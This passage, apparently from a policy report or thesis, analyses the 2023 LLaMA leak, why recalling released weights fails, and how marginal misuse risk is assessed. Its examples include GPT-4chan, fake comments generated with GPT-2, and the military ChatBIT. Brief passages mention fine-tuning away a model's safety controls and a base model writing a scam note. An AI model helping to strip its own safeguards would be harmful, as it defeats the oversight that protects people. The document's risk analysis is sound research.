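The actual 16-bit files look smaller than calculated mostly because computers often use a slightly larger gigabyte. The 4-bit files are larger than calculated because they also store the extra numbers for scale.

The programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp on 10 March, a week after the leak. According to its early documentation, its main goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit weights. Gerganov described the original version as "hacked in an evening". The program did not need a graphics processor. It contained no weights, so Meta's complaint about unauthorised copies did not apply to it.

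Within days, people got LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, and on Google's Pixel phones, according to Willison's running account for 11 to 14 March in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. An older Pixel 5 took one second per token, or around seven minutes for a 300-word page, which made it more a demonstration than a useful tool. Laptops were more practical. Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and somebody else ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100. The A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 16-bit weights but enough for an 8-bit version.

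### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA was built to continue text, so a user who typed a question might get more questions back. On 13 March a group at Stanford University announced a version that followed instructions.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions with answers. To generate these, they prompted text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, using 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples. Generating the collection cost less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100.

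The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 179 blind comparisons, preferring Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. Chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so the two models may have differed somewhat. The tests covered only single requests, such as writing an email, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary. They also found that Alpaca made things up more readily than OpenAI's model, and that it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

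Stanford put a demonstration of Alpaca online with a content filter, a hidden statistical watermark so that others could recognise its output, and terms that prohibited commercial use. On 21 March, the day GitHub disabled llama-dl, Stanford closed the demonstration, citing "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". It could withdraw the demonstration completely because it controlled the servers, but the training code and data stayed public. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that more than 2,400 users had forked the code by early April. Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, had published Alpaca-LoRA, a variant that could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi and had its own online demonstration.

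Stanford did not publish Alpaca's weights at first, and asked Meta for guidance. It later released a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which a user adds to the LLaMA weights to recover Alpaca. The file is useless without LLaMA, so releasing it did not give Meta's model to people Meta had not approved, although anyone could download the LLaMA weights from the torrent.

Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), from an academic research group, describes a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for about $300 on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Using GPT-4 as the judge, LMSYS reported more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality in what it called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". That score is weak evidence of how good Vicuna was, but the $300 cost confirms that Stanford's low cost was not a one-off. LMSYS also published its weights as differences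 from LLaMA's, to comply with Meta's licence.

### Abilities that arrive after release

A developer also cannot stop people from making published weights more useful. Ten days after the leak, people had adapted LLaMA to follow instructions, which Meta had not trained it to do, and to run on hardware that Meta had not designed it for. A pre-release assessment covers the model as it is at that time, but the harm and benefit depend on what people can do with it in later years, using methods that may not exist yet.

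Tatsunori Hashimoto, who worked on Alpaca, told The Stanford Daily he thought much of its performance came from LLaMA, so the base model was "still a key bottleneck". On his account, fine-tuning mostly made existing abilities easier to use. If he is right, a developer could anticipate many of the changes by fine-tuning the model and testing the result before release. Stanford's experiment had a budget of $600, which Meta could have afforded.

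Such tests can cover only the methods that the developer thinks of. They also give the developer little information about how much adapted versions will cost to run. A 4-bit file has no new abilities, but it can run on a laptop when the original model needed a data-centre processor. A developer that had assumed only laboratories could run the model would have misjudged who might misuse it. L, the loss from a harmful release in the earlier formula for the value of waiting, is therefore hard to estimate on the day of release, because it depends partly on other people's later work.

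Adaptation also makes a release harder to undo. A takedown notice for LLaMA's weights does not clearly cover a file of the differences between the original and adapted weights, a training recipe or a program that runs the model, all of which are useful to someone who already has a copy.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had disabled a model before LLaMA, for reasons unrelated to copyright. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, on millions of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for hateful and extremist content. He let the model post on the board without telling its users, and offered the weights on Hugging Face. After an outcry, which Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, discussed with users, the company restricted access to the model and then disabled it.

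With GPT-4chan, the host wanted the model gone and its maker wanted to share it, the reverse of the LLaMA case. Hugging Face didn't have to wait for a copyright complaint, which suggests that enforcing a host's own rules can be a faster way to remove a model than using the law. Disabling the page ended easy access to GPT-4chan at one address, but it didn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. Even without a surviving copy, someone else could have repeated the fine-tuning, because GPT-J and the collection of posts were both public.

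### Copies still in use

LLaMA's weights were back on Hugging Face within weeks. Featherless' *jeffwan/llama-7b-hf* (2023) lists an upload of the 7-billion-parameter version dated 27 March, three weeks after Meta's first takedown requests. The uploader wrote on Hugging Face that the copy was for research and offered to delete it if it broke any policy. The uploader had copied the licence statement from another upload of the same weights, under the name decapoda-research. Featherless' *baffo32/decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (2023) lists a copy of that upload dated 10 April.

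The best measurements of later use come from a different upload, by the user huggyllama. Its *llama-7b* page on Hugging Face showed 193,615 monthly downloads in February 2025 and 189,033 in June 2026, a fall of about 2%. According to the page, the files are only for people Meta has approved who have lost their copy or had trouble converting it. The page was still up more than three years after the leak, so either Meta had not asked for its removal or the request had failed. The first seems more likely, given how readily Hugging Face complied in 2023.

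This is heavy use by Hugging Face's standards. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The figures show that the weights have stayed in circulation, but not how many people use them or for what. An automated test that fetches the model every night can add about thirty downloads a month, and many of the downloads may come from researchers who use the old model as a fixed point of comparison. The figures also exclude copies that people pass on privately.

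By February 2025, this upload's page also listed 17 fine-tuned versions of the model and 590 adapters, which are small files that modify a model without replacing its weights.

The largest LLaMA has drawn less activity. Its files had become hard to use with current software, so a volunteer converted them to a newer format. Hugging Face's *LLaMA-1-65B-GGUF* page lists versions from 13.7 to 121 gigabytes, with a warning that the smallest lose significant quality, and showed 270 downloads in a month. When a file format becomes obsolete, one interested person can convert the model for everyone else. An older conversion, Hugging Face's *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, was still available in July 2026.

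Old models in general remain popular. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises figures for January to August 2026, in which none of the 25 most downloaded models was from 2026. Older models have an advantage in any ranking that counts past downloads, so this is weak evidence about current preferences. LLaMA has certainly become less important. By March 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models had almost a billion cumulative downloads, far more than the whole Llama series. A spammer choosing a model in 2026 would have little reason to pick one from February 2023.

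### What a recall can do

Meta's requests had most effect on organisations it could easily identify. Stanford, for instance, published Alpaca's weights only in a form that respected the licence. The effect has continued with later models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc* reports that, around May 2026, a project that altered Llama models said it had removed them after a legal notice on Meta's behalf. A company that built a product on the leaked weights would have risked a lawsuit from Meta, a much richer company. But not every company has been deterred. Featherless, a business that runs models for its customers, lists both of the 2023 re-uploads in its catalogue and describes the licence of the first as non-commercial.

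The takedown requests made LLaMA harder for casual users to find. Someone who followed a link to Hugging Face on 7 March 2023 might find nothing there and have to learn to use a torrent or wait for the next upload, which could discourage people with only a passing interest. This effect lasted a few weeks at most, because people re-uploaded the model so soon and llama.cpp was meanwhile making it much easier to run. A host that continuously searched for and removed new copies could keep the model harder to get for longer.

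The takedowns did not stop anyone determined to get the model. A developer cannot fix this by persuading more people to delete their copies, because one remaining copy is enough to start a new torrent. If 1,000 people have a copy and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it after a recall, the chance that every copy disappears is about 1 in 23,000. For even odds, each person would need a 99.93% chance of deleting their copy.

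## What misuse followed, and what it can prove

Meta could not undo the LLaMA leak, and copies of the model are still in circulation. Whether the leak hurt anyone is a separate question. Nobody can recall GPT-2 either, but nobody needs to if people use it only for harmless purposes such as writing poetry. In the earlier formula for the value of waiting, irreversibility makes waiting worth considering, while the stakes depend on p and L, the chance and severity of harm. Both can be close to zero even when a release is permanent.

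Whether a release caused harm and whether it could be undone are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The lack of a disaster after GPT-2's release may support the view that OpenAI overreacted in 2019, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have reversed the release if one had occurred. People alarmed by the LLaMA leak may count the surviving copies as damage, but a copy harms no one unless someone misuses it.

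### A test with fake public comments

A few days before OpenAI published the full GPT-2, Max Weiss used the smallest version to write fake public comments and submit them to a US government website, as a demonstration. A federal agency was collecting comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* explains that Weiss fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter model on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states, then generated 179,034 new ones. He read 2,082 of these and kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant. A program submitted them between 26 and 30 October 2019, and they made up 55% of the comments the agency received. On 4 November, the first working day after the comment period ended, Weiss told the agency what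 he had done and withdrew them.

He also paid people online to tell the fake comments from the real ones, and counted only the answers of the 108 who had first shown they could spot obvious fakes. They were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. They judged 69% of the fake comments and 67% of the real ones to be human writing, so they mostly assumed that a person had written each comment.

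The test conditions made the generated comments harder to detect. Weiss had discarded about half of the comments he read, the texts were short, and respondents spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. An official who knew Medicaid well and read slowly might have done better. But selecting good samples is easy, and busy officials may also read quickly.

Weiss's experiment shows that the smallest GPT-2 model was good enough to fake short comments on a narrow subject. It is not evidence of harm from the November release, because OpenAI had published that model on the first day as the least risky of the four. In the Cornell study, readers found news stories from the 355-million-parameter model less credible than those from the larger models, but a news story is much harder to fake than a short comment. OpenAI staged the release by model size, which was only a rough guide to what a deceiver could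 do with each model.

Successful deception does not necessarily cause much damage either. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the Administrative Law Review, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for American regulators at that time. Part of the explanation may be that an agency has to consider relevant comments but does not have to side with the majority. Weiss also worried that fake comments would waste officials' time and drown out real people, which could happen even if the agency's decision did not change.

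### What people expected from LLaMA

In March 2023, CyberScoop reported that it was "eminently possible" to generate spam or disinformation with the leaked model, but that more harmful uses would take fine-tuning and a fair amount of skill. Others expected personalised spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, worried more generally that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each additional model in wide circulation raised the chance of somebody finding a dangerous ability.

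LLaMA alone can't prove Clark wrong, because his prediction was about many models over time. The prediction about phishing is hard to check because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it. To blame the leak, an investigator would have to establish that a machine wrote the message, that the machine was LLaMA, and that the sender's copy came from the leak rather than from Meta. Kapoor and colleagues faced a similar problem when they found sellers on hidden websites advertising tools that find software flaws automatically. They could not tell whether those tools used open models.

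### ChatBIT

One documented case probably involves the first LLaMA. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's models. They had fine-tuned the model to answer questions on military subjects, to help analyse intelligence from public sources.

Accounts disagree about which Llama the Chinese researchers used. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) names "Llama 2 13B" but says that Meta released it in February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. The version of the story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2024), published under the same title, omits the date. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also names Llama 2, but describes a model that Meta introduced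 in early 2023 and trained on a trillion tokens, which fits the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (RSIS, 2025) still named Llama 2 in July 2025.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), who built ChatBIT, write in the abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that they started from "LLaMA-13B". They compared the result with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of the first LLaMA. ChatBIT was therefore very probably adapted from the model that leaked.

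The abstract gives no source for the weights used in ChatBIT, so it doesn't show that the model came from the leak. The team may have got the weights through Meta's application process, which was open to university researchers, since both institutions Reuters named besides the military academy were universities. It could also have used the torrent or a re-upload on Hugging Face. If Meta approved an applicant who passed the files on, the fault lay in the approval process and the licence, and the team might have had the model even without the 4chan post.

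It is also unclear whether ChatBIT did any harm. It beat Vicuna by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. That lead is small, given that ChatBIT was trained on military questions and Vicuna was not, and similar wording does not guarantee accuracy. The Reuters story made the result sound more impressive by saying that ChatBIT had outperformed models about 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4". The 90% figure seems to come from LMSYS's informal test of Vicuna, which compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and used GPT-4 only as the judge. Reuters found no statement of whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

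Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with 100,000 dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those tokens are for training a model from scratch, while the records were for fine-tuning. Stanford had fine-tuned Alpaca on only 52,000 examples.

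Other Chinese military researchers did use Llama 2. Cheung describes work on electronic warfare and simulated combat at two state-owned arms companies. Meta published that model deliberately, so the leak did not supply it. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report from a security company, judges it very likely that China's military and defence industry have used open models, including foreign ones, to develop intelligence tools. This is better evidence of interest in open models generally than of harm from the first LLaMA.

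Meta told Reuters that the military use was unauthorised. According to Dawn, Meta also called the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of its model irrelevant, given how much China was already investing in AI. Meta was in effect arguing that the marginal risk was low, because the researchers could have managed without LLaMA even if they misused it.

### How to measure marginal risk

Whether that defence holds depends on what the researchers would otherwise have used. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for answering questions like this, which they adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats:

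1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could improve the defences, perhaps with the help of open models.
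6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The comparison in the fourth step can be with hosted access rather than with a world that has no AI. The analyst then has to ask how well the host's safeguards work instead of assuming that they work.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study of targeted phishing, for example, left out both existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. It therefore could not show how much harm open models added, though phishing with them may still be harmful.

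The framework can also count against open models. In their two examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and good defences were hard to find. It may matter that Pineau was one of the 25 authors, since Meta has an interest in how people judge open models, but the second finding went against that interest.

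Weiss considers a campaigner with a laptop and less than $100 who wants to flood an agency with comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission had already received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet access, of which probably fewer than 800,000 were unique and genuine. Simple programs had produced most of the rest by swapping phrases in a template, so investigators could later recognise them by their repeated wording. Comments generated with GPT-2 lack that repetition.

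GPT-2 also saves labour compared with writing varied comments by hand. Writing 1,001 comments at five minutes each would take a person about 83 hours, while reading 2,082 generated comments and discarding half would take about eight hours at the speed of Weiss's respondents. The model therefore did add some risk, but the defences are cheap. Weiss recommended that websites check whether a visitor is human, and suggested that they could also ask for a working email address or telephone number, neither of which depends on who or what wrote the text. The largest uncertainty is how much the number of comments sways agencies, since fake comments matter less if it does not.

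When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, anyone could already produce convincing short comments with the smallest model, so the full model added almost nothing for this purpose. It might have added more for longer texts, where the larger models had an advantage.

A fraudster could have used the leaked LLaMA weights to write thousands of personalised phishing emails. Fraudsters were sending such emails before language models existed, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch them whether a person or a machine writes them. In March 2023 a fraudster could also have tried ChatGPT, at the risk of a refusal or a closed account. LLaMA mainly added the ability to generate good text on a computer that no company monitored. But comparable open models followed within about two to five months, and a fraudster could then have used those instead. If those models would have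 appeared just as soon without the leak, most of its marginal harm must fall within those months. If the leak hastened them, it also contributed to their later misuse.

The same reasoning partly supports Meta's defence in the case of ChatBIT. By June 2024, when the paper appeared, the researchers could have downloaded Llama 2 without anyone's approval, and a licence forbidding military use had not stopped their colleagues elsewhere. The leak may have let them start earlier, but they could probably have done the same work without it.

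### What silence is worth

All of these judgements rest on misuse that people have noticed, and a developer cannot automatically see what happens on a stranger's computer. In 2019 OpenAI could watch public forums for talk of misuse, but it could not observe the use itself. Weiss announced what he had done, and the ChatBIT researchers published in a journal. A competent fraudster would hide the misuse, so the recorded cases are a poor sample of all cases.

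Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims report half of all phishing campaigns written with leaked copies of LLaMA. Investigators recognise a fifth of the reported campaigns as machine-written and trace a tenth of those to the leaked model. They would then trace only one campaign in a hundred to LLaMA. If there were 100 campaigns, there would be a 37% chance that they traced none. If there were 1,000, they would almost certainly trace at least one.

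A lack of traced cases would therefore be weak evidence against scattered misuse and better evidence against misuse on a very large scale. Victims would notice some harms without any tracing, such as a drained bank account or a failed hospital computer, but they couldn't tell investigators whether the attack depended on an open model.

The argument has limits for critics of open release as well. Nobody can count misuse they can't see, and the lack of monitoring is not itself evidence of harm. Hosted access makes monitoring possible, but Kapoor and colleagues note that the host may be unable to tell whether a request to find flaws in a program comes from a criminal or from the engineer who maintains it.

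### More capable models

The low level of documented harm from GPT-2 and LLaMA is a poor guide to releasing much stronger models. Even if both releases were harmless, two cases are too few to show that such releases are safe. If one release in ten caused serious harm, there would still be an 81% chance that two in a row caused none. The models of 2026 also differ from these two in what people can do with them, which is the difference that matters for predicting harm.

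In a June 2026 thesis on managing risks before release, James Zhang describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the company published in August 2025. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The leading open and closed models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, so its misuse record is no evidence of what people might do with a model that gives competent laboratory advice.

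OpenAI's tests suggested that releasing gpt-oss could add to biological risk, but open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had similar scores. Compared with those models, its marginal risk was small. Each developer can make the same argument by comparing its model with the previous developer's release, so the total risk can build up in small steps, as it could with GPT-2's staged release. Zhang, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, warns that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

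The two episodes' evidence about copying does apply to more dangerous models. Such a model would be as easy to copy as LLaMA if it were small enough to download, and people would have more reason to want it. They could also adapt it after release, as they did with LLaMA.

Judgements about particular threats can go out of date quickly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. By 2026 Zhang was citing an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term, and Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release because of its cybersecurity abilities. If an open model with similar abilities follows, attackers will have the same tool as defenders and will need only one unfixed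 flaw.

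## Whether release norms expected diffusion

Between the announcements of GPT-2 in February 2019 and LLaMA four years later, researchers published several sets of advice on how to release a language model. Meta had a warning about replication, leaks, adaptation and cheap use at home if these researchers had told developers to expect them, and a plan to follow if the researchers had also explained what to do when a control failed.

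### Advice from 2019

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* how soon someone else could build the model. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning. The earlier GPT had taken eight processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he allowed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and he doubled this to cover trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to put them in for about $20,000. He expected another organisation to succeed after at least a couple of months.

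This was a good forecast. The Brown University students published their copy of GPT-2 after six months, and the computing would have cost them about $50,000 at market prices.

Howard thought the delay was useful because it gave people time to prepare, as security researchers do when they report a software flaw privately before publishing it. But he expected the worst misuse to come from foreign governments, which could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

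By November OpenAI also assumed that others would replicate its models, and Solaiman and colleagues described other ways models would spread. They expected language models to move from servers to personal devices, and noted that Hugging Face had already converted the smallest GPT-2 to run on Apple's phones and tablets. They also expected better tools to let less skilled people use the models. They wrote that a developer sharing a model privately faced a trade-off between the number of partners and the chance of premature release, "accounting for hacks and leaks".

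They recommended that laboratories develop frameworks for weighing the risks and benefits of publication, build legal and technical systems that let outsiders help analyse risks, and set up channels for discussing unpublished work with one another. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models under the same terms, as geneticists do with some of their data. This would save a lot of negotiation, but one bad approval could expose every model in the scheme.

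None of the recommendations covers what a developer should do after a leak. The closest is the summary of OpenAI's agreement with its partners, which barred them from passing the model on. OpenAI could give a partner written notice of a serious breach, and the agreement would end if the partner did not fix it within 30 days. A partner could supply a missing progress report in that time but could not undo a leak. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that if misuse appeared in public, OpenAI would have to alert the people affected and work out a plan with others, but they called the right procedure for such warnings an open question.

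### Review panels and boards

OpenAI had worked since 2019 with the Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies and research groups, on guidelines for publishing risky research. The partnership's resulting paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), makes six recommendations for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. It recommends that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work, at a length that depends on how much the work contributes. It also recommends that conferences send risky papers to a separate panel, which could ask the authors to cut some details, stage the release or restrict the code to vetted people.

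LLaMA shows two weaknesses in this approach. First, Meta published the model and the paper itself, so no conference panel could intervene. The Partnership on AI knew about this gap and encouraged researchers to follow its advice even when nobody was reviewing them. Second, a model can be a modest scientific advance and still change who can use the technology. LLaMA mattered more for being cheap to run than for setting records. The Partnership recognised that a small improvement could push a technology past a tipping point, and left such cases to the separate panel.

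It also suggested that the field consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on publishing dangerous biological research. That board once recommended that scientists remove parts of their work but reversed its decision after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the scientists would have complied.

In a 2021 report on foundation models, researchers at Stanford University made the more specific proposal that a neutral board decide who got early access. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) described how a similar board might work in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. A researcher would submit a proposal of two or three pages, including a plan for managing ethical and security risks. At least three members of the board would review it, one of them from the developer. The board would recommend approval, rejection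 or delay. The developer would make the final decision, but the public would know if it had overruled the board.

Liang and colleagues expected models to spread in several ways. They warned that even a release aimed at researchers could let someone obtain a model and use it without safeguards. They also thought a sufficiently detailed paper could be as useful as the model itself to a group with enough money, though papers usually left too much out. To guard against leaks, they relied on the security plan in each proposal, but they did not say what the board or the developer should do if a researcher's plan failed.

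A board like this could not have handled the demand for LLaMA. Meta counted more than 100,000 requests. At three reviews per request and an hour per review, they would have occupied one full-time reviewer for about 150 years. Many people would not have applied if they had needed to write a proposal, and the queue would have kept the number of copies low for a long time, so the board might have prevented a leak mostly by being slow.

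Meta was already running a simpler version of such a process for OPT-175B, which it had offered under a non-commercial licence since May 2022, the same month as the Stanford proposal. OPT-175B apparently hadn't leaked by the time LLaMA did, but that may have been luck, and it may have made gated access look safer than it was.

### A warning four weeks before the leak

The most accurate warning about leaks came on 5 February 2023, less than four weeks before the LLaMA torrent appeared. Irene Solaiman, who had led the work on OpenAI's 2019 report before moving to Hugging Face, wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a developer could not fully monitor whether approved users were sharing their screens, their passwords or the weights themselves. She cited the Stable Diffusion leak as a reason to build leak prevention into a staged release. She added that licences were hard to enforce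 once people could download a model, and that lawsuits were slow and expensive.

Solaiman was less accurate about hardware. She wrote that ordinary consumer machines were unlikely to support "large and powerful models", so the cost of equipment would itself be a barrier. This was true of OPT-175B. But five weeks after her paper appeared, Georgi Gerganov published the program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook. LLaMA's smaller versions were also capable, so a model's size was no longer a reliable sign of its ability.

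| Advice | Replication | Leaks | Adaptation | Cheap local use | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard, February 2019 | Expected, after a couple of months or more | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | Use the delay to prepare, and defend with the same tools |
| Solaiman and colleagues, November 2019 | Expected | Expected to become likelier with more partners | Expected | Expected, on phones and other devices | Warn those affected and agree a plan, by a procedure still to be worked out |
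| Liang and colleagues, May 2022 | Possible for rich groups, but hard from a paper alone | Possible even with access for researchers only | Expected, in ways no developer could fully foresee | Not discussed | Each researcher has a security plan |
| *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, February 2023 | Expected to be easier with published code and training details | Expected, with a recent example | Expected, including removal of safety controls | Thought unlikely for large models | Prevent leaks, and enforce licences where possible |

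### Foreseen, but without a plan

The table only weakly supports reading this history as a failure of foresight. All the texts treated replication as a real possibility, and OpenAI had written about the risk of leaks more than three years before LLaMA. The clearest error was about local use in 2023, though OpenAI's 2019 report had pointed in the right direction.

A better explanation is that people saw the problem but had no agreed way to act on it. The Partnership on AI wrote in 2021 that the field lacked common norms for responsible publication. Liang and colleagues said much the same about release in 2022, and Solaiman found no standards body in February 2023. Researchers also disagreed about who was responsible for misuse. Solaiman cited a survey in which only about half of those who worked on language technology thought that professionals should answer for later misuse of a system they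 had released.

Release norms can influence developers even when they aren't binding. Several groups copied OpenAI's caution in 2019, and Meta screened applicants for LLaMA when it could have published the model immediately. But Meta could follow the custom of gated access and still decide how many people to approve and how closely to check them. By the OpenAI report's reasoning, the number of recipients was a large part of the risk.

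The lack of a plan for a leak probably mattered less than it seems. Meta could have prepared expiring links and a search for new copies, but neither would have stopped the torrent. A developer can do much more before it sends out the first copy, by assuming that a large gated release will probably become public.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that publishing a model would cause an expected loss of 10, and that a leak would do as much harm as publication. If a developer gives the model to 1,000 researchers, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 63% and the expected loss is 6.3. With four such partners, the expected loss is 0.04. A developer that would not accept a loss of 10 should hesitate over 6.3, however carefully it words the licence. OpenAI's sentence about hacks and leaks hints at this calculation but doesn't show how quickly the risk grows with the number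 of recipients.

### The senators' letter

In June 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta on behalf of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law and called the spread of LLaMA predictable. They asked whom Meta had consulted about the risk, what other precautions it had considered, and whether it could have given researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers. They also asked whether it had rules for deciding when a model was too capable to publish, and what it had changed since the leak. The earlier guidance had left most of these matters to each developer.

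The senators said Meta appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment. They cited how little Meta had written about preventing abuse in the LLaMA paper and its accompanying documentation, compared with what OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is fair criticism of what Meta told the public, but it does not show what the company did internally.

They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA was a base model, not a finished assistant, so it is not surprising that it complied. Training it to refuse would have made the official version more cautious, but people who downloaded it could have retrained it.

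In their letter, the senators complained that once LLaMA was public, it would always be available to criminals, while a company with a hosted model could respond to abuse. They did not call for a ban on open models. They accepted that access to a complete model allowed research that was harder with a closed system, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could harm competition.

Some people in the field still took the letter as a threat. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that politicians could use such letters to discourage open models without passing a law. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, asked what the US government could do about the Falcon model, which an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just published. Neither an American rule nor a norm among American laboratories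 would have bound that institute.

Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed that there were no "strong community norms about acceptable practice" and wanted governments and researchers to develop some. But he supported the release of models like LLaMA, which he thought too limited to be an unacceptable risk. He also argued that language models would have spread almost as much if Meta had never released LLaMA, because Falcon was even better. That argument was easier to make in June than in March, before Falcon was published and before developers had seen how many people wanted a model like LLaMA.

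The senators asked for answers by 15 June. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he told employees at a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research".

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

On 18 July, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence. It still required people to fill in a form, but no longer selected them by their research record. The senators had suggested hosted access, but Meta instead made the weights more widely available.

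The leak came before this change but may not have caused it. Meta had other reasons to publish. It had trained the first LLaMA on public data to make the work compatible with open-sourcing, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. By the end of May, MosaicML and the institute in Abu Dhabi had also given away models. If Meta had restricted Llama 2, programmers could have built on those instead.

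The leak may have added to these reasons. Meta had just seen a limit on access fail, so it had less reason to think another would work. It had also seen programmers outside the company make LLaMA cheaper to run and easier to use that spring, for free. These benefits would have been hard to predict from OPT-175B, which few people could run.

Meta's plans from before 3 March would help to show how much the leak affected its decision to publish the next model openly. The leak changed little if the company already intended to do so, but probably changed a lot if it was preparing another application process. The public record supports only the weaker conclusion that the leak made open release an easier choice.

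Stanford HAI's *Considerations Governing Open Foundation Models* cites a finding by the UK's competition regulator that, as of August 2023, open release was the most common way of releasing publicly disclosed models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman found that large companies had become more closed since GPT-2. Both findings can be true, because a count of models gives a small one from a start-up the same weight as GPT-4, and Solaiman also found that developers were more open with smaller language models. Meta's open release of Llama 2 was therefore typical of models overall but unusual for one of the largest companies.

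Meta did not keep that policy for every model. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights, and in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. The leak therefore can't have committed Meta to openness permanently, and the company could probably have kept Llama 2 closed in 2023. Each change of policy applied only to new models, so keeping Muse Spark closed did not affect the copies of Llama that people already had.

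### Planning for lost control

More recent guidance is written for developers who, like Meta after the leak, cannot control a model once it is released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing set of safety procedures for developers that publish their most capable models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops such models. Many of the original procedures relied on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. The framework identifies these procedures and replaces them with measures that do not require such control.

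One change is that the developer should test the most dangerous model a capable attacker could make from the weights, as well as the version it intends to publish. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user, from ordinary people who run the model unchanged to groups with resources like the developer's own. They stress that these groups affect one another. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger just because most people lack the skill to produce it.

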